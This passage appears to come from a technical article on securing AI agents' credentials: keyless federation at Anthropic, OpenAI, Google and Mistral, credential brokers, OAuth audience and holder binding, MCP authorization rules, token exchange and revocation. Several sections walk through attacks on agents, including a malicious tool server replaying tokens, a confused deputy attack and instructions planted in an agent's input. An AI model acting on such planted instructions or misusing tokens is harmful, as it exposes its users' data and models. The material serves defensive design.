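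OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for SPIFFE* covers the same exchange for documents that SPIRE issues. OpenAI and Anthropic limit the new token's life differently. Suppose an agent exchanges an identity document that has six minutes left. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, OpenAI's token can't outlast the document or last more than one hour, so the agent gets at most six minutes. Anthropic allows up to twice the remaining time, here 12 minutes. Its rules also set a limit, which is one hour by default and one day at most.

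Anthropic warns that federation is "only as strong as the upstream identity provider". A thief who steals the cluster's signing key can impersonate the release agent at every service that trusts the cluster. Careless rules are probably a more common danger. In OpenAI's example, a job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated tasks, has an identity that includes its code repository and branch. One condition ends in a wildcard that matches every branch, and another requires the main branch. Without the second condition, anyone who could run a job from their own branch could get the token. Changing a federation rule can therefore give someone access to a model, just as handing over a key would, so companies should treat it as a high-impact operation.

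Mistral, a French AI company, guards against a related setup mistake when an administrator links a program to a service account. According to Mistral's *Workload identity federation*, the platform generates a random value, and the administrator must produce a signed cluster token that contains this value. The platform then reads the program's name from the token instead of having the administrator type it. This prevents typing errors and shows that the administrator controls the program.

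Federation does not automatically reduce what a credential allows. By default, Anthropic's token gives the same access as an API key for the customer's workspace. Federation also does not always bind the token to its holder. OpenAI lets a program identify itself with a certificate, but it still returns a bearer token. The program must show an accepted certificate again when it calls the API, and OpenAI checks the certificate and the token independently. Someone who steals a token therefore also needs a certificate that OpenAI accepts, but not necessarily the one used to obtain the token.

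### Which AI providers accept short-lived credentials

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral all document a way to call at least some of their services without a stored API key. Anthropic announced general availability of its method on June 17, 2026, in *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*. For Gemini models on Google Cloud, Google Cloud's *Configure application default credentials* recommends an API key for testing and the cloud platform's own credentials for production. Google's separate Gemini API for developers still uses keys.

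| Provider | Access without a stored API key | Where API keys remain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All Claude API endpoints, including those for managing an organization | Accepted alongside federation |
| OpenAI | Most of the API; Codex, its coding agent, in beta | Administration of an organization and a few other operations |
| Google | Gemini through Google Cloud | The Gemini API for developers |
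| Mistral | Workflow programs in a customer's Kubernetes cluster | Programs that cannot present a signed token |

OpenAI's federated tokens do not work for the endpoint that deletes a model or for the Admin API, for which OpenAI tells customers to use an admin API key. A company that has moved all its agents to short-lived tokens may therefore still have a permanent key for some of its most sensitive operations.

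Google is replacing its standard keys, which identify only a project, with keys tied to a service account. It scheduled the Gemini API to start rejecting standard keys in September 2026. The new keys allow finer control, and Google says it can quickly block those it detects in a leak. But they are still stored secrets that work for anyone who copies them.

Some customers can also go through another company to reach models without a key. Oracle's *Generative AI IAM-Based Authentication* shows a call to xAI's Grok using Oracle cloud credentials. OpenRouter's *Workload identity federation* describes keyless access to a service that passes requests to many models, available only on its Business and Enterprise plans.

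Setting up federation does not by itself stop an agent from using its old key. Anthropic warns that its software looks for an API key before it tries federation, so it will use a key left in the agent's settings without any message. Mistral's software also uses the key when both are available. OpenAI's Codex does the opposite, using federation whenever federation settings are present. In Anthropic's migration guide, customers set up federation while the old key still works, remove the key from every place that supplies it, confirm that the agent now uses federation, and then revoke the key. If a company skips the revocation, any copy of the key that leaked earlier still works.

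### How common stored keys still are

Providers still support API keys. Anthropic's *Authentication* recommends them for local development, prototypes, scripts and servers whose owners control how they store secrets. Otsuka and colleagues cite survey figures on shared keys which suggest that many companies use API keys beyond these cases.

Most counts of hard-coded keys (keys written directly into a program) come from companies that sell protection against them. Quokka, a mobile security vendor, scanned 250,000 apps and found hard-coded Google API keys in 39.5% of them, or nearly 99,000, according to PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI*. It found only a little over 35,000 different keys, so each key appears in several apps on average. The scan covered ordinary mobile apps, so it does not measure how many AI agents have keys in their code. GitGuardian's count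 of secrets in Model Context Protocol files is closer to that measure, but it also comes from a vendor and gives no total from which to calculate a rate.

The article does show how an old key can become an AI credential. Another security vendor, Truffle Security, tested a Google key that a website had published years earlier as a harmless project identifier. The key now worked on the Gemini API, although the site's developers had changed nothing. A company that reviews its keys only when it creates them would miss the new access.

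### Credential brokers

Suppose the release agent has to post each new version on an outside status page that accepts only a permanent API key. The company can give the key to a credential broker, a separate program that makes the call for the agent. The agent authenticates to the broker with its workload identity and describes the call it wants. If the broker's policy allows the call, the broker adds the key, sends the request and returns the response. The agent never has the key, so it cannot log the key or reveal it to someone who plants instructions in the agent's input.

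This differs from a vault, which stores secrets safely but gives them to the agent on request. Google Cloud's auth manager can work either way. Agents can retrieve API keys and OAuth tokens from it, as they would from a vault. But when a company combines it with Google's Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, the gateway decrypts users' credentials itself, and Google Cloud says the agent can never access them in raw form. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* lists the auth manager as a preview.

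Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems that keep credentials with an intermediary. MiniScope forwards an agent's requests for the length of a session without giving the agent a reusable credential. In SUDP, a custodian carries out an operation only if it matches what the user approved. According to their comparison, such designs depend on the agent being unable to bypass the intermediary. If a copy of the status-page key is still on the build machine, the agent can use it directly.

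The broker also has to control where it sends the key. If the agent can supply any web address, a hijacked agent can have the broker send the key to an attacker's server. Some services include parts of a request in their error messages, so the broker should also remove the key from responses before passing them to the agent. Even with these precautions, the broker will make harmful calls that its policy permits. For example, a hijacked release agent can ask the broker to post a false announcement without ever having the key. But cutting off the agent at the broker ends its access to the status page, whereas an agent that had copied the key could keep using it from somewhere else.

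Keeping all the keys in one place also concentrates the risk. Suppose a company has 40 agents with five different keys each. If each agent's runtime has a 2% chance of a break-in during a year, the company can expect to lose four keys a year (40 × 5 × 0.02). If it moves all 200 keys to a broker with a 0.5% chance of a break-in, the expected loss falls to one key a year (200 × 0.005). The company loses fewer keys on average as long as the broker is harder to break into than a typical agent. But it now has one chance in 200 each year of losing every key at once, which was practically impossible when the keys were spread across 40 runtimes. A loss of this kind happened in 2025, when attackers stole refresh tokens that Drift, Salesloft's chat product, held for its customers.

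A broker therefore needs stronger protection than the agents it serves, and it should hold as few permanent keys as possible. If the status page started accepting federated tokens, the company could delete the page's key from the broker, leaving one less key for a thief to steal.

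## Audience binding: making a token useless at other services

A broker keeps permanent keys away from an agent, but the agent still has to send its short-lived tokens to the services it calls. Every service that receives a bearer token holds a working copy of it. A malicious service, or an intruder who can read a service's logs, can present that copy to a different service. Audience binding lets the second service detect that the token was issued for a different service and refuse it.

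### What the audience field means

Jones defines the audience claim, `aud`, as the intended recipients of a JSON Web Token. Its value is a list of case-sensitive strings, or a single string if the token has only one recipient. A service that handles the token must reject it if none of these strings is the service's own identifier.

This rule applies only when the field is present, and Jones makes the field optional, so a token with no audience can pass at every service that trusts its issuer. Bertocci closes this gap for access tokens by requiring the field. If the client doesn't specify where it will use the token, the authorization server has to fill in a default. The server must also use a different identifier for each resource.

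Scope and holder binding also narrow what a token can do, but in other ways:

| Limit | In the release agent's token | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | `aud`: the registry | Where the token works |
| Scope | `scope`: `models:read` | Which operations it permits |
| Holder binding | `cnf`: a fingerprint of the agent's key | Who can present it |

Some companies try to use scope in place of audience by putting a service's name in the scope value. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) notes that this isn't always feasible. Typical scopes, such as `channels:read`, describe an action but not the service where it would be performed.

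A token that covers several scopes and several services permits every scope at every service. Suppose the release agent needs to read from the evaluation store and the registry, and write to the deployment service. If it requests one token with `read` and `write` scopes for all three, it gets six permissions instead of three. The extra ones let it change evaluation results, replace models in the registry and read the deployment settings. Three separate tokens, each with only the scope needed at one service, would avoid this.

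### Requesting a token for one service

Campbell and colleagues standardized a parameter called `resource`, with which a client tells the authorization server where it intends to use a token. Suppose Ana has approved the release agent's access to all three services, and the agent holds a refresh token, R1. To fetch a model, the agent sends this request (with line breaks added, and without the part in which it proves its own identity):

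```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.lab.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=refresh_token
&refresh_token=R1
&scope=models:read
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fregistry.lab.example
```

The authorization server checks whether Ana's approval and the company's policy cover the registry. If they don't, it returns an `invalid_target` error and issues no token. Otherwise it returns an access token with the registry's address in `aud`, and it should leave out any scope the registry doesn't use. The agent then sends the token to the registry with its request for the model.

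When the agent is ready to deploy, it asks for another access token and gives the deployment service's address as the `resource`. The refresh token stays valid for everything Ana approved, so narrow access tokens don't reduce what a thief can do with a stolen refresh token.

The parameter's value must be a complete address. Campbell and colleagues recommend the most specific address that covers the whole interface the client will use. Specificity matters most on a host that serves several customers. If the address doesn't identify the customer, one customer may be able to use a token to reach another's data.

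### The registry's checks, in order

Bertocci lists the checks a service must make on an access token in this format. The last two steps below come from other parts of the OAuth standards and the registry's own rules.

1. The registry reads the token's header and confirms that its type is `at+jwt`. This keeps out ID tokens, which tell an application who has logged in and have a similar layout.
2. If the authorization server encrypts its tokens, the registry decrypts this one. It should reject an unencrypted token if the two had agreed on encryption.
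3. It compares `iss` with the issuer it trusts, and the two must match exactly.
4. It looks for its own identifier in `aud`.
5. It verifies the signature with one of the issuer's published keys, and rejects any token whose header gives the signing algorithm as "none".
6. It confirms that the token has not expired.
7. If the token has a `cnf` field, it checks the caller's proof that it holds the matching key.
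8. It decides whether the scope and its own rules permit this particular operation.

A failure in any of the first six steps produces `invalid_token`, and a failure in step 8 produces `insufficient_scope`. According to Jones, the order matters only where one step needs the result of another, as when the registry has to decrypt a token before reading its fields. But the registry must not act on any field until it has verified the signature, because anyone can write a token with the right audience.

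Developers can get even the simple comparison in step 4 wrong. If the registry's identifier is `https://registry.lab.example` and the token has the same address with a trailing slash, an exact comparison fails. A developer under pressure may fix this by accepting anything that begins with the registry's address. The registry will then also accept a token for `https://registry.lab.example.attacker.example`, a host that belongs to someone else. Correcting the identifier on one side is safer.

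### A malicious tool server replays a token

Suppose an engineer connects the release agent to an outside tool server at `https://notes.example`, which turns evaluation results into release notes. An attacker runs this server. When the agent first calls it, the server refuses the request and directs the agent to get a token with the scope `models:read` from the company's own authorization server. Ana sees her company's real login page and approves. The agent sends the new token to the tool server, and the attacker uses it to call the registry.

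The IETF's security guidance calls this a counterfeit resource server attack. It works against clients that get a service's address from a user, an administrator or another system instead of having it built in. Agents that discover tools while running are clients of this kind.

If the token is a bearer token, the result depends on both the authorization server and the registry:

| Audience in the token | Registry checks `aud` | Registry skips the check |
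|---|---|---|
| `https://notes.example` | The registry refuses the call | The attacker downloads models |
| One value for all the company's services | The attacker downloads models | The attacker downloads models |

The attack fails only if the authorization server writes a narrow audience in the token and the registry checks it. An authorization server that has a list of every company service's address can stop the attack earlier by refusing to issue a token for `https://notes.example`.

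The protection also requires the agent to request a token for the address it will contact. If the agent requests a token for the registry but sends it to the tool server, an attacker who controls the tool server can use it to call the registry, which will find its own identifier in `aud` and accept the call. The IETF therefore advises using the real address of the service as the audience. The software that opens the agent's connection should set `resource` to the address it connects to, because planted instructions can change the value if the language model chooses it.

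Even with a correct audience, the tool server still receives the evaluation results and can plant instructions in the release notes it returns.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP client inside the AI application connects to MCP servers, which offer tools such as a database query or a file search. A server can run on the user's machine, where the application starts it and communicates with it through the server's standard input and output (STDIO). It can also run elsewhere and communicate over HTTP.

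The protocol's authorization rules have changed quickly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the changes in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. The first version required no authentication for remote servers, which they attribute to the protocol's origin as a way to connect local tools. The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth, and the June 2025 revision added the `resource` parameter and required servers to check each token's audience.

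Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, in the revision dated July 28, 2026, describes how a client gets access to a protected server. The client calls without a token, and the server answers with status 401 and the location of a document that lists its authorization servers. The client sends the user to one of them to approve access, receives a token and repeats the call. Four rules limit where tokens can go:

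- The client must send the `resource` parameter when it asks for the user's approval and again when it requests the token, even if the authorization server doesn't support the parameter.
- The client must not send an MCP server any token that did not come from that server's own authorization server.
- The MCP server must accept only tokens issued for it.
- The MCP server must not pass the client's token on to another service.

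The current draft on the official Model Context Protocol website contains the same rules. Under these rules, the agent in the example must request a token for `https://notes.example`, and the registry would have to refuse that token if it were an MCP server.

The July rules also deal with a counterfeit authorization server. Before sending the user to log in, the client records the expected issuer, and it later compares this with the issuer in the response. If they differ, the client must not send the authorization code anywhere. But if the response doesn't include an issuer and the authorization server never advertised that it would, the client proceeds, so users of older authorization servers don't get this protection.

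Authorization is optional in MCP, as it already was in the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Servers that use HTTP and support authorization "should" follow the specification, which in standards means this is strongly recommended, with exceptions allowed. Local STDIO connections are exempt, and local servers should instead get their credentials from their environment, meaning the settings the application passes to them at startup.

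The exemption makes sense for the connection, because the application starts the program and communicates with it directly. But it doesn't address the credential in those settings, which is often a static API key like those GitGuardian found in MCP configuration files. A local server can therefore follow the specification while holding a key that has no expiry or specified audience and isn't bound to a holder.

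### Why a server must not forward the client's token

Suppose the company runs its own MCP server at `https://tools.lab.example`, which lets agents search the registry. An agent calls it with a token issued for the tools server. If the tools server forwarded that token to the registry, a practice called token passthrough, it would not need to get its own token for the registry.

A registry that checks the audience will reject the forwarded token. To make forwarding work, someone has to change the registry to accept tokens for the tools server, or give both services the same audience. Either way, every token that reaches the tools server then also works directly at the registry. If the tools server lets certain agents search only released models, those agents can bypass it and request anything from the registry that their scope allows. Calls from the tools server also carry the agent's token,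 so the registry's log may not show whether the agent or the tools server made a call.

The Model Context Protocol rules instead require the tools server to use a separate token issued by the registry's authorization server. This requirement affects many deployments. Of the 119 servers Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 called an outside service on the user's behalf, though the researchers did not measure how many forwarded the client's token.

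Using a separate token leaves the tools server with authority of its own, which an attacker may be able to borrow. Suppose an MCP server gives agents access to a code-hosting service, where it has registered once, under a single client identifier for all its users. An attack can then go as follows:

1. Ana approves the MCP server at the code-hosting service and uses it for a month.
2. The attacker registers a client of his own with the MCP server and gives his own web address as the place to send responses.
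3. He gets Ana to click a link that starts a login for his client.
4. The code-hosting service recognizes the MCP server, sees that Ana has already approved it and doesn't ask her again.
5. The MCP server sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. He exchanges it for a token and can now reach Ana's code through the MCP server.

This is a confused deputy attack, and audience checks don't prevent it because every token involved has the correct audience. The protocol requires such a server to ask the user to approve each newly registered client before the server forwards her to the outside service. At step 4, Ana would see a request from a client she doesn't know.

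Step 2 is often easy. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in client registration at 96.6% of the servers they tested. Some servers accepted any response address from an anonymous caller, and some accepted client identifiers that nobody had registered.

### Authorization servers that ignore the request

Campbell and colleagues recommend that an authorization server restrict a token to the requested resource, but they don't require it. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) lists what deployed servers may do instead. A server may ignore the resource parameter and issue an unrestricted token, substitute a different resource, or accept some of the requested resources and silently drop the others.

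The client usually can't tell which of these happened. The standard response doesn't include the resource, and Bertocci forbids clients to read the token itself, because the issuer may change its format at any time. Even a client that read it might learn little, because an audience can be an abstract name such as `urn:example:api`, with no visible connection to the address the client is calling.

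McGuinness and Hanson propose that the authorization server return the resource with the token, so that the client can check that it matches the request before using the token. In the attack on the registry, the agent would learn that its token was for something other than `https://notes.example` and could discard it. The proposal is an individual draft and depends on authorization servers adopting it. Servers that have ignored the `resource` parameter since its publication in 2020 may be slow to adopt the proposal.

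It also relies on clients making the comparison. The IETF's guidance advises against a similar idea, in which the authorization server publishes a list of safe destinations for clients to check, because research has shown that many clients fail to carry out security checks properly. This objection has less force for a company that writes its own agent software, since it can implement the comparison once in a shared library.

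Until such a response is common, an administrator setting up an agent can test the authorization server by requesting a token for an address that doesn't exist and seeing whether the server rejects the request. If it issues a token, she can decode it by hand and check the audience.

An MCP server must reject tokens that were not issued for it. If the authorization server does not support audience binding, a compliant MCP server will therefore reject every token. The quickest way for a developer to get the server working is to remove the audience check, but the server will then accept tokens issued for other services.

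### One audience for many services

A company may give all its services the same audience, often because the authorization server does so by default. Campbell and colleagues warn that any service that receives a token issued for that audience can then use it at all the others.

Suppose the registry shares an audience with 19 other services, and each of the 20 independently has a 1% chance of a break-in during a year. The chance of at least one break-in that year is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). An intruder at any of the services can collect the tokens that agents send there and try them at the registry. If each service has its own audience, an intruder has to break into the registry itself to collect tokens that work there, and the chance of that is 1%.

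Scope can reduce this damage. A token that an agent sends to the company's calendar probably doesn't include `models:read`, so the registry would refuse it at step 8. This helps only if the services use different scope names. If both accept a scope called `read`, a calendar token with that scope would pass the registry's scope check.

The authorization server has to issue more tokens when services have separate audiences. This small amount of extra work is worthwhile for the registry and the deployment service. A company that finds it too much work to use separate audiences everywhere could let its low-risk services share one and keep separate audiences for its high-impact services.

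### What measurements show about deployed servers

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, searched the internet for remote MCP servers and confirmed that 7,973 were live. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 29% used a static token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. At about 70% of the servers, therefore, a client could not use OAuth to request a token for that server alone.

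*Exposed by Design* (2026) found less use of OAuth, which was missing from 380 of the 414 servers it examined closely. In a larger pool of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands and required no authentication. Some servers that required a static token accepted an empty or easily guessed one. The two studies' figures for OAuth use, 30% and 8%, presumably differ so widely because the studies found and selected their servers differently.

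Both studies looked only at servers that anyone on the internet could reach, so neither figure describes MCP servers in general. Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, which its owner had meant to keep internal but which let any caller query more than 5,000 records.

The team tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The tests required servers that let any client register, so the team had to exclude 316 candidates that enforced strict company access controls. The flaw rate may be lower among those servers.

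None of the nine kinds of flaw in the study is a missing audience check. The researchers also assumed that the MCP servers were honest, so the study does not cover the replay attack on the registry. They found that many servers have no token to check and that others handle logins badly, but they did not measure how many OAuth servers would accept a token issued for another service.

A company can easily test whether its own services reject tokens issued for other services. It sets up a test service that does nothing, requests a token for it with a scope that the other services recognize, and presents the token to each of them. Every service should return `invalid_token`. A service that carries out the request has failed the test. One that returns `insufficient_scope` has probably failed too, because it seems to have accepted the token and refused the request only because of the token's permissions.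 Repeating the test after each software update would show whether someone had removed the check.

### Holder binding

An audience check doesn't protect the registry if the thief has a token meant for it, such as one from its own log. Holder binding, the key check in step 7, covers this case. The IETF's guidance describes two methods of holder binding in practical use.

The first, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), works through signed messages. RFC 9449 defines it:

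1. The release agent creates a pair of keys. When it requests a token, it includes the public key and a signature made with the private one. The authorization server puts the public key's fingerprint in the token's `cnf` field.
2. For each call, the agent signs a short proof that contains the HTTP method, the address it is calling, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
3. The registry checks the signature and compares the key's fingerprint with the one in the token. It also confirms that the method and address match the request, that the hash matches the token and that the proof is recent. To prevent reuse, it can remember the identifiers of recent proofs.

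If the agent sends a DPoP token to the malicious tool server, the attacker receives the token and one proof. The registry rejects that proof because it contains the address `https://notes.example`, and the attacker lacks the key needed to sign another. This protection holds even if the token was meant for the registry.

Mutual TLS, which RFC 8705 applies to OAuth, uses the encrypted connection instead. Ordinarily only the server presents a certificate, but with mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves that it has the private key. The authorization server records the certificate's fingerprint in the token, and the registry compares it with the certificate on the connection. The agent doesn't have to sign each request. But many companies handle encryption at a load balancer in front of their services, which then has to pass the certificate's details to the registry in a way that outside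 callers cannot imitate.

Audience binding and holder binding stop different attacks:

| Attack | Audience check alone | Holder binding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server replays its own token at the registry | Stops it | Stops it |
| Tool server replays a registry token that the agent sent by mistake | Fails | Stops it |
| Thief copies a registry token from the registry's log | Fails | Stops it |
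| Hijacked agent presents its evaluation token at the registry | Stops it | Fails |
| Malicious code in the agent's runtime requests a registry token and uses it | Fails | Fails |

Holder binding stops more kinds of theft than audience binding does, but a hijacked agent still has the correct key. In the fourth row, therefore, only the audience restriction makes the registry reject the agent's token. This restriction helps only if the authorization server would also refuse to issue the hijacked agent a registry token.

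Holder binding is also harder to introduce, because the client, the authorization server and the service all have to support it. Under MCP's July 2026 rules, clients send tokens in a header marked `Bearer`, whereas DPoP uses its own header type. Tokens bound to a certificate can travel in the `Bearer` header, but operators of public tool servers have little reason to require certificates from clients they don't know. Audience binding is therefore the more practical protection against replay for most agents that use outside tools today. The IETF recommends using both kinds of binding where possible.

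### When the thief can use the key

The last row of the table is the hardest case for holder binding. If the release agent keeps its private key in a file next to its token, a thief who can read one can probably read the other. With both, he can sign proofs from his own machine, and the registry can't distinguish his requests from the agent's.

The company can instead keep the key in a security module, which signs on request and never releases the key. A thief who copies files from the machine then cannot use the token. Malicious code in the agent's runtime can still request signatures from the module, so holder binding protects the token only while the attacker cannot reach the module, as the IETF notes.

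An intruder may try to extend his access by having the module sign proofs dated an hour ahead and saving them for later. DPoP lets the registry prevent this by supplying a random value that it changes often and requiring each proof to include a current one. The intruder can't have proofs signed in advance for values he hasn't seen. Once the company removes his code from the runtime, any token he copied becomes useless to him as soon as the current value changes. If he had also copied the key, he could keep using the token until it expired.

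## Passing limited authority along a chain of agents

Audience binding and holder binding also restrict honest agents. An agent that receives a token addressed to it can't use that token at any other service. So when one agent calls a second agent and the second calls a service, each call needs its own token.

Suppose the release agent delegates preparing model files to a packaging agent at `https://packager.lab.example`. The release agent calls it with a token whose audience is that address. The packaging agent has to fetch the model from the registry, which would reject this token because of its audience. The release agent could also send its own registry token. But if that token is bound to the release agent's key, the packaging agent can't use it. If it is a bearer token, the registry will log the packaging agent's calls as the release agent's.

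### Exchanging one token for another

The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues lets the packaging agent trade the token it received for one that the registry will accept. It sends the authorization server a request with four main parts:

- the subject token, which identifies the person whose authority the call will use (here, the token the release agent sent);
- the actor token, which identifies the party that will act (here, the packaging agent's own workload identity document);
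- the address of the registry;
- the scope it needs.

These are the claims of the token that the packaging agent received:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.lab.example",
  "sub": "ana@lab.example",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://auth.lab.example",
    "sub": "release-agent"
  },
  "client_id": "release-platform",
  "aud": "https://packager.lab.example",
  "scope": "models:read models:write",
  "iat": 1791363600,
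  "exp": 1791364200,
  "jti": "b20f6d13c8a7"
}
```

At 09:02 it exchanges that token for this one:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.lab.example",
  "sub": "ana@lab.example",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://auth.lab.example",
    "sub": "packaging-agent",
    "act": {
      "iss": "https://auth.lab.example",
      "sub": "release-agent"
    }
  },
  "client_id": "packaging-platform",
  "aud": "https://registry.lab.example",
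  "scope": "models:read",
  "iat": 1791363720,
  "exp": 1791364020,
  "jti": "e94a7710d25c"
}
```

Ana is still the subject, because the call uses her authority. The audience is now the registry, and the permission to write has gone. The new token expires at 09:07, three minutes before the original. The outer `act` field identifies the packaging agent as the current actor, and the release agent has moved one level in. When the packaging agent is ready to store the finished files, it can make a second exchange for a token that permits writing. (Both listings leave out `cnf`, which would contain the release agent's key fingerprint in the first token and the packaging agent's in the second.)

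Token exchange can undo audience binding if the authorization server doesn't authenticate the client requesting the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that anyone who has stolen a token could then exchange it for other tokens. For example, a thief who copied the first token from the packaging agent's log could get one for the registry. The server should therefore authenticate the client and confirm that the original token was addressed to that client. If the first token also includes the optional `may_act` field, which identifies who may become the actor, and the field lists the packaging agent, the server can refuse an exchange by any other agent.

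### Delegation and impersonation

The second token is a delegation token because it identifies Ana and both agents. A client that sends no actor token can get only an impersonation token, which identifies Ana alone. The standard lets the authorization server leave the actor out of the issued token even if the client sends an actor token.

An impersonation token can still be narrow in scope, short-lived or single-use, but the registry can't apply stricter rules of its own to the agent than to Ana.

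### What the standard leaves to the issuer

The standard requires the registry to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a call. Earlier actors are listed only for information. Suppose the company doesn't want its notes agent, which reads documents from outside, to obtain any models. If the notes agent asks the packaging agent for one, the registry receives a request from the packaging agent on Ana's behalf, and it is not allowed to refuse that request because the token lists the notes agent as an earlier actor. The company has to enforce its rule earlier, by having the authorization server refuse the exchange or the packaging agent refuse the request.

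Nagabhushanaradhya (2025) proposes in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* that the receiving service check the whole chain. Each step would record who delegated, to whom, when and with what scope. The service would confirm that each recipient is the next step's delegator and that no step has a wider scope than the one before. This would let the registry reject the notes agent's request. But the proposal puts the chain in ID tokens, which a registry that follows Bertocci's checks rejects as access tokens. It is also one author's design, and the paper does not measure how it performs.

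The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, either. In the example, the smaller scope and earlier expiry come from the company's authorization server policy. That server could refuse any scope missing from the original token, but this rule fails when services use different names for their scopes. If the packaging agent's scope is `package:run`, someone has to decide that it corresponds to `models:read` at the registry. A mistake in that mapping would give every packaging job too much access, and the tokens would look normal.

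An exchange can also produce a refresh token. Jones and colleagues say it typically won't, but they allow it for clients that need access after the original credential expires. For high-impact operations, the server should not issue a refresh token, because it would let a sub-agent keep renewing authority meant for one task.

Token exchange also adds traffic to the authorization server, which has to issue 25 tokens for one task if the release agent calls five sub-agents and each calls four services. Three other designs reduce this traffic or extend the chain to places a single authorization server can't reach.

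### Transaction tokens inside one company

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a token for use within a trust domain, a group of services that share a set of security controls. The first service to receive a request exchanges the caller's access token for a transaction token. Services further down the chain must pass this token on unmodified, so the whole request needs only one exchange.

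The audience of a transaction token is the entire trust domain, so the company gives up separate audiences for its services. In return, the token can describe the operation it is for. The sample token in the draft is for buying 100 Microsoft shares and lasts six minutes. A token for Ana's release could specify the model version, and the registry could then refuse to serve any other version, which it could not do with the scope `models:read` alone.

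Anyone who copies a transaction token can replay it, which is why the draft calls for lifetimes of minutes or less. It also suggests that services remember each transaction's identifier to detect reuse. A transaction token may still outlive the access token it came from, if the issuing server's policy allows it. A service can also request a transaction token by sending an unsigned statement of which user it is acting for. The issuing server must authenticate the service and decide whether to trust it, since an intruder in a trusted service could request tokens in any user's name.

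The draft's format records which service requested the token but has no field for the agents that handle it later, so the packaging agent would not appear. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes fields for the agent that is acting and for the person or system that started it. This is an individual's draft, and its April 2026 version was due to expire on October 6. The main draft, last revised on July 30, 2026, is further along. The OAuth working group has reached consensus on it and plans to submit it for approval in December.

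### Access across company boundaries

Ana's company may also use an outside evaluation company, which has its own authorization server and has no reason to accept tokens from hers. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, build on the fact that many companies already accept each other's logins. The exchange works as follows:

1. Ana logs in through her company's identity provider, and the release agent's application receives an identity assertion, a signed statement of who she is.
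2. The application exchanges the assertion at the identity provider for a grant addressed to the evaluation company's authorization server.
3. It presents the grant to that server, which already trusts the identity provider for logins, and receives an access token for the evaluation service.

The evaluation company still issues its own tokens and decides what they permit, and Ana's company can stop the process at step 2. But the design only works where the trust already exists, and an agent that discovers a new service while running usually can't rely on that.

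The document, also known as Cross-App Access, is a working-group draft whose revision 04 is dated May 21, 2026. A more general draft on carrying identity and authorization between domains is closer to publication. According to one implementer's report, the IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), the IETF's steering group had approved version 15 of that draft by June, and it was waiting for final editing.

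### Tokens that the holder can narrow

In all these designs a server narrows the token, but with macaroons, a format from 2014, the agent can narrow it without a server. Macaroons use HMAC, a function that computes a fingerprint of a message with a secret key. Nobody can produce the right fingerprint without the key, or work backwards from a fingerprint to the key.

Let *K* be a secret key that the issuer shares with the registry. The issuer gives the release agent a macaroon with the identifier *id* and the signature *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*). Before passing it on, the release agent adds two conditions, using each signature as the key for the next:

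- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "model is atlas-7")
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "time is before 09:05")

It sends the packaging agent the identifier, the conditions and *s*₂, but keeps *s*₀ and *s*₁. The packaging agent can add a third condition by computing *s*₃. It can't remove the second condition, because it would need *s*₁ to make a valid signature without that condition. The registry starts from *K*, recomputes the signatures and checks that the request meets every condition. Biscuits, a newer format, use public-key signatures, so a service can verify them without holding a key that could forge them.

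South recommends token exchange where a central server manages the agents, and these formats for looser networks, where contacting the issuer at every step would be slow or impractical. Their cryptography prevents a sub-agent from widening the authority it receives, whereas token exchange relies on the issuer's policy to prevent this. But nothing makes the first agent add the right conditions. According to Zhou and Zhang, a research system called CAPMAS matches the scope to the meaning of the task, then uses macaroons to keep later agents within it. If that scope is too broad, the macaroon will still grant the excess authority. The issuer also has no record of the narrowed copies.

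| Method | Who narrows the authority | Contact with an issuer | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The authorization server | At every hop | Published standard |
| Transaction tokens | The domain's token server | Once per request | Working-group draft, submission planned for December |
| Identity-assertion grant | The identity provider and the other company's server | Once at each company | Working-group draft |
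| Macaroons and Biscuits | Any holder | None after the first token | In existence, but outside the OAuth standards |

### When the user withdraws consent

At 09:03 Ana realizes she chose the wrong model and withdraws her approval. The authorization server revokes the release agent's tokens, but the packaging agent already has its own token for the registry. Jones and colleagues describe a token exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the two tokens. Whether revoking the first also revokes the second depends on the implementation. If the registry checks only the token's signature and fields, the packaging agent can keep reading models until 09:07.

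The delay can be much longer if each token in a chain gets a fresh lifetime. Suppose three companies issue the three tokens in a chain, each token lasts *L*, and the second and third companies never learn of Ana's withdrawal. If the first agent received its token just before the withdrawal, the second can exchange it just before it expires, and the third can do the same with the next one. The last token then works for almost 3*L* after the withdrawal, or almost 30 minutes with ten-minute tokens. The standard doesn't require issuers to prevent a new token from outlasting the old one, but there is good reason for every issuer to do so, because it limits the delay to *L*, however long the chain.

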